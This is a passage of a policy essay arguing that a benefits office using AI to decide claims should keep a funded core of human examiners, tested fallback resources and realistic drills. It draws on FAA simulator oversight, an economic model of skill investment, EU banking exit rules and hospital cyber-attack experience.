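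A flight simulator automatically loses its approval if the owner moves it, it misses its inspection, or its master guide goes missing and the owner doesn't replace it within 30 days. Between 2019 and 2024 the FAA carried out about 450 first evaluations and more than 3,300 routine re-tests, so most of the work of keeping simulators trustworthy comes after the first approval.

The benefits office could copy much of this. Its master guide would be a set of claims with answers that experienced people had agreed on. A simulator or tutor would lose its approval if the law changed, the supplier altered the software, or the answers went missing.

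The office would want a fixed copy of its tutor, because earlier test results may no longer apply once a supplier updates it. People can't check every reply a language-model tutor might give, but they can check its lessons and model answers and test a large sample of its replies. The office could then keep that exact version on its own machines, under a licence that outlasts the contract. The copy would still need new lessons whenever the law changed. Of the seven resources, the tutor is probably the one an office could most easily do without, since people learnt the job before AI tutors existed.

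The comparison with aviation has limits. The FAA has a real aircraft to compare a simulator with, but the office can compare a practice claim only with people's judgement of the right answer. The FAA's evaluations also show only that a simulator behaves like the aircraft, not that pilots learn well from it.

Approving simulators also takes skilled people. The number of simulators rose from 190 in 1990 to 1,181 in 2025, but the FAA unit that checks them grew only from 23 staff to 25. It coped partly by inspecting reliable simulators less often. One owner asked to return to more frequent checks, but officials told GAO they would not consider such requests. The inspectors are qualified on about 35 types of aircraft but would need about 110 to cover every simulator, so owners have to supply pilots who know the aircraft. The unit also lacks people who can write new standards.

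New inspectors take a two-week course and then train for three to six months beside experienced colleagues. They do routine re-tests on their own for at least a year before they start training for first approvals. An office that waited until the withdrawal to set up a similar team could lose well over a year, and would have no experienced inspectors to train it.

### A retained core of ten

Suppose the office decides 100,000 claims a year and once employed 200 examiners, so each decided about 500. If it kept ten examiners to decide claims from start to finish without AI, they would handle 5,000 a year. They would cost about 5% of the old payroll, or 7.5% if they were senior people who earned 50% more than average.

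The archive would gain 5,000 human decisions a year. Because a random sample includes few unusual claims, the office should give the core some random claims and some difficult ones. The random claims would show how often people and the AI disagree, and the difficult ones would keep the examiners in practice. Since difficult claims take longer, the office might need one or two more people to reach 5,000.

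At the earlier rate of two trainees per examiner, ten examiners become 30, then 90, then 270, so the office passes its old strength in the third round, after six years if each round takes two. The office could lose two of the ten before the rebuild and still recover in three rounds, because eight would become 216, but seven would fall short at 189. If a third of the recruits failed, the original ten would grow to only about 127 in three rounds, and the office would need a fourth.

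Claims would keep arriving all this time. Suppose the AI stopped on the first day, examiners kept up their full caseload while supervising, and each trainee decided half as many claims as an examiner. The office would decide about 260,000 of the 600,000 claims it received in six years, leaving 340,000 people waiting. A core of ten is therefore enough to regrow the workforce but far too small to run the office in the meantime. The office would need to withdraw the AI gradually or, if it lost the AI suddenly, take emergency measures such as borrowing staff or making provisional payments.

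It would also need posts for the recruits. No budget office would fund 190 empty posts for ten years, but the law that allows AI to decide claims could release funding and hiring authority if the AI stops work for more than a month. The law could also specify who may give recruits the power to sign. Otherwise, a hiring freeze could keep recruits out even if the core were ready to teach them.

Nearly all of the core's ten salaries would be an extra expense, because the AI could decide its 5,000 claims for very little. Those salaries may also make up most of the remaining examiner payroll, which would make them an easy target for cuts. But ten years of the core would cost about as much as running the old office for six months. An office that kept nobody and managed to borrow two experts would need five rounds instead of three, which would take four more years. Whether the core is worth paying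 for depends on how likely a withdrawal is, and nobody can estimate that with much confidence.

### Why an employer may invest too little

An employer left to itself may not keep enough people in practice, and a recent economic model helps explain why. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) considers an employer whose AI sometimes fails but otherwise does a task better than its worker. In each of two periods, the employer chooses the worker's "engagement", meaning how much of the work goes through the worker rather than the AI alone.

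Let *s* be the worker's skill, *α* the quality of the AI's work, *π* the chance that the AI fails, and *h* the level of engagement, from 0 to 1. The expected output is:

(1 − *π*) × [*α* + *δh*(*s* − *α*)] + *πs*

The first part covers the times when the AI works. The worker is less skilled than the AI, so *s* − *α* is negative and engaging the worker lowers output. *δ* sets how much difference the worker makes. The last part covers the times when the AI fails and the worker has to do the task alone. Engaging the worker lowers output today but builds skill that the employer may need later.

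Workers in the model forget when the AI does everything and learn when they take part. They need a certain level of engagement just to stay at the same level of skill:

*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

Here *γ* is the rate of forgetting and *φ* is the rate of learning. Singh and colleagues set these to 0.3 and 0.5 in some of their illustrations. At those values, workers need 57% engagement to keep their skill if the AI fails 45% of the time, and 92% if it fails 5% of the time. A more reliable AI gives them fewer chances to practise alone, so they have to take a larger part in the ordinary work.

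But a more reliable AI also gives the employer less reason to pay for building workers' skill. If workers can't leave, the employer picks a target level of skill for the second period and engages each worker just enough to reach it. It engages the least skilled most, because they have the most to gain and their skill is cheapest to build. In one illustration, if the employer expects the AI to fail 35% of the time in the second period, the target is about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. At an expected failure rate of 30%, the target falls to about 0.08, and at 10%, investing in skill isn't worth the money. A benefits office would tolerate only far lower failure rates, so only the direction of the change applies there.

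An AI that does better work but fails just as often has no such effect, because the employer still needs the worker as often as before.

When workers can move between two employers that pay the same wages, however, an employer can attract people by offering work that builds their skill. It focuses on workers who are already nearly as good as the AI. In the second period, a more capable AI increases engagement because workers have more to learn, while a more reliable AI can increase or reduce it.

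Workers take their skills with them when they leave. If workers don't care much about how a job develops their skills, employers invest no more in those skills than they would if workers couldn't leave, and usually less. Sometimes one employer trains workers and another waits to hire them. In one example, the employer that did no training earned 3.6% more per worker, although the example assumes that the AI fails 72% of the time in the first period.

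Singh and colleagues' results are theoretical, and some depend on how they assume people learn. In their model, workers practise alone only when the AI fails, so they get less of this practice as it becomes more reliable. A retained core avoids this problem because the office can keep 5% of claims away from the AI however reliable it is.

### Who should pay, and when

A public agency has reasons to invest more than the model's firm does. The firm loses revenue when its AI fails, but when a benefits office loses its AI, the harm falls largely on sick people who can't take their claims elsewhere. The model also uses averages, so it treats an AI that fails on one claim in 100 much like an AI with a 1% chance of failing on every claim for a whole period. Examiners could handle the scattered failures, but a complete shutdown would leave the office with the backlog described above.

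The office also needs its core to teach. In the model, a worker's skill is useful only for the work that person does, but in a rebuild each member of the core could eventually account for 27 examiners. The office should therefore keep some of its best people and pay for more skill than everyday failures require. If nobody else decides such claims, it may have little competition from other employers, but its examiners could still leave for law firms or insurers, whose offers would be hard to match on government pay scales.

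But agencies also have a reason to invest less. In the last period of the model, an employer whose workers can't leave stops investing, because it has no later failures to prepare for. A director who expects to move on next year is in a similar position, because cutting the core would improve this year's budget and leave the rebuild to a successor.

The decision to keep a core of human examiners shouldn't be left to each year's director. The legislature could require a minimum core in the same law that lets AI decide claims, and fund it from the savings on salaries. The funding has to start on the day the AI does, because the office can then keep ten of its 200 examiners. Five years later, it might have to train ten new ones from scratch.

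The supplier should pay to hand over records in ordinary formats and to keep the service running during a planned withdrawal, since only it can do these things. The office should agree the price before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another supplier. Central government could pay for a team that approves simulators and tutors for several agencies, because few offices could justify one of their own.

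### Boredom and fading skill

The core's members might get bored deciding claims that a machine could decide in seconds, and the best of them could most easily find other work. The office could make the job more attractive by giving them the difficult claims, appeals, checks on the AI and some teaching. This fits Singh and colleagues' model, in which people may choose an employer for the skills they will gain, but nobody has tested it on a retained core.

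Their skill could fade as well. An examiner who decides 500 claims a year should stay good at ordinary ones, but may forget how to handle a problem that comes up every two years. Simulated cases could provide practice with these rare problems. Members of the core might also start using AI quietly to save time, as some participants in the programming experiment did. The office should give them computers with no access to AI and occasionally watch them work.

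The core examiners also need practice at teaching. If examiners stay for ten years on average, a core of ten loses about one a year. If training takes two years, the office would need about two trainees at any time to replace those who leave. The trainees would cost extra, but they would keep the core in practice and give the office a regular chance to check whether its manual, simulator and exams work.

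### Reserves that exist only on paper

An office can have all seven resources in its plans and still be unable to use them. Europe's banks show how this can happen. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires most financial firms to have an exit plan for every outside computer service that supports a critical function. A firm must be able to move the work to another supplier or take it back in-house without disrupting its business, and the plan must be "sufficiently tested". The contract must oblige the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period and guarantee that the firm gets its data back in an accessible format if the supplier goes bankrupt. A further regulation, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 10 Exit from and termination of the contractual arrangements*, requires a separate plan for each contract,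 which must be "realistic" and "feasible".

Many banks would struggle to carry out such a plan. The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area and collects data on their suppliers. Its *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that 82% of the critical functions these banks had outsourced would be difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of those, 95% would also be difficult or impossible to take back in-house, so both options would be difficult or impossible for about 78% of all outsourced critical functions. The figures are from the end of 2023, before the Act applied, so they don't show whether it has helped.

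Later evidence suggests progress has been uneven. According to the ECB (2026), some banks are behind on renegotiating contracts and planning for disruption. The consultancy EY reports that in several of the first audits under the Act, firms had adjusted their documents shortly before the inspection, and the documents still lacked depth. An agency could just as easily prepare for an inspection by listing retired examiners who had never agreed to come back.

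Ireland's hospitals had to work without computers in May 2021, when the public health service switched off all its systems after a cyber-attack. Recovery took more than four months. For *A resilient workforce* (2023), Moore, Khurshid and colleagues held group discussions with 36 staff about what happened. Many staff had never kept records on paper, so more experienced colleagues had to train them. The attack hardly affected services that still used paper. Radiotherapy stopped, and clinicians had to reconstruct some treatments from memory. The backup systems held only 7 to 15 days of basic patient data, which soon became useless.

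The participants were volunteers, and their accounts can't show how safe the care was. But the review *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* found the same pattern elsewhere. Junior doctors who had trained entirely on digital systems struggled with paper, and younger nurses writing on social media felt that their older colleagues coped better. The older staff in these hospitals served as a retained core that nobody had planned, and they will eventually retire.

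Drills can reveal such weaknesses earlier. Four Swiss hospital pharmacies each practised twice for a disaster with about 50 casualties, according to *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*. They carried out 69% of the expected actions the first time and 84% the second. The time they needed to gather a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to five. After the first drill, three of the pharmacies wrote their first disaster plans, and the fourth improved its existing one. This suggests that a drill can help staff develop a vague intention into a usable plan, though the study involved only four pharmacies and didn't test computer failure.

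A drill is only as realistic as its assumptions, though. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a drill in which 60 staff at a South Korean hospital used a computer model of the hospital to practise for the loss of patient records and the ordering system. They got all seven fictional patients from registration to payment. But the scenario assumed that the hospital's network and internal messaging still worked, and staff wrote prescriptions with an emergency program that ran on that messaging system. The drill was useful practice for a partial failure, but it would not pass the independence test. The panel that scored it also rated the hospital's readiness at only 80%, partly because of problems with user permissions.

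However, the study's figures imply that it took about 79 hours of staff time, compared with about 150 for the hospital's conventional drill the year before.

The benefits office should run a harsher version. An outside auditor would choose the day and switch off the AI, the tutor's online service and every file that people hadn't checked. The core would decide that day's share of claims with what was left, and the auditor would publish how many claims it finished and what was missing. Once a year, the office should test whether it can still teach. Two people who had never decided a claim could spend a month with the core and the independent resources, then take the first part of the exam.
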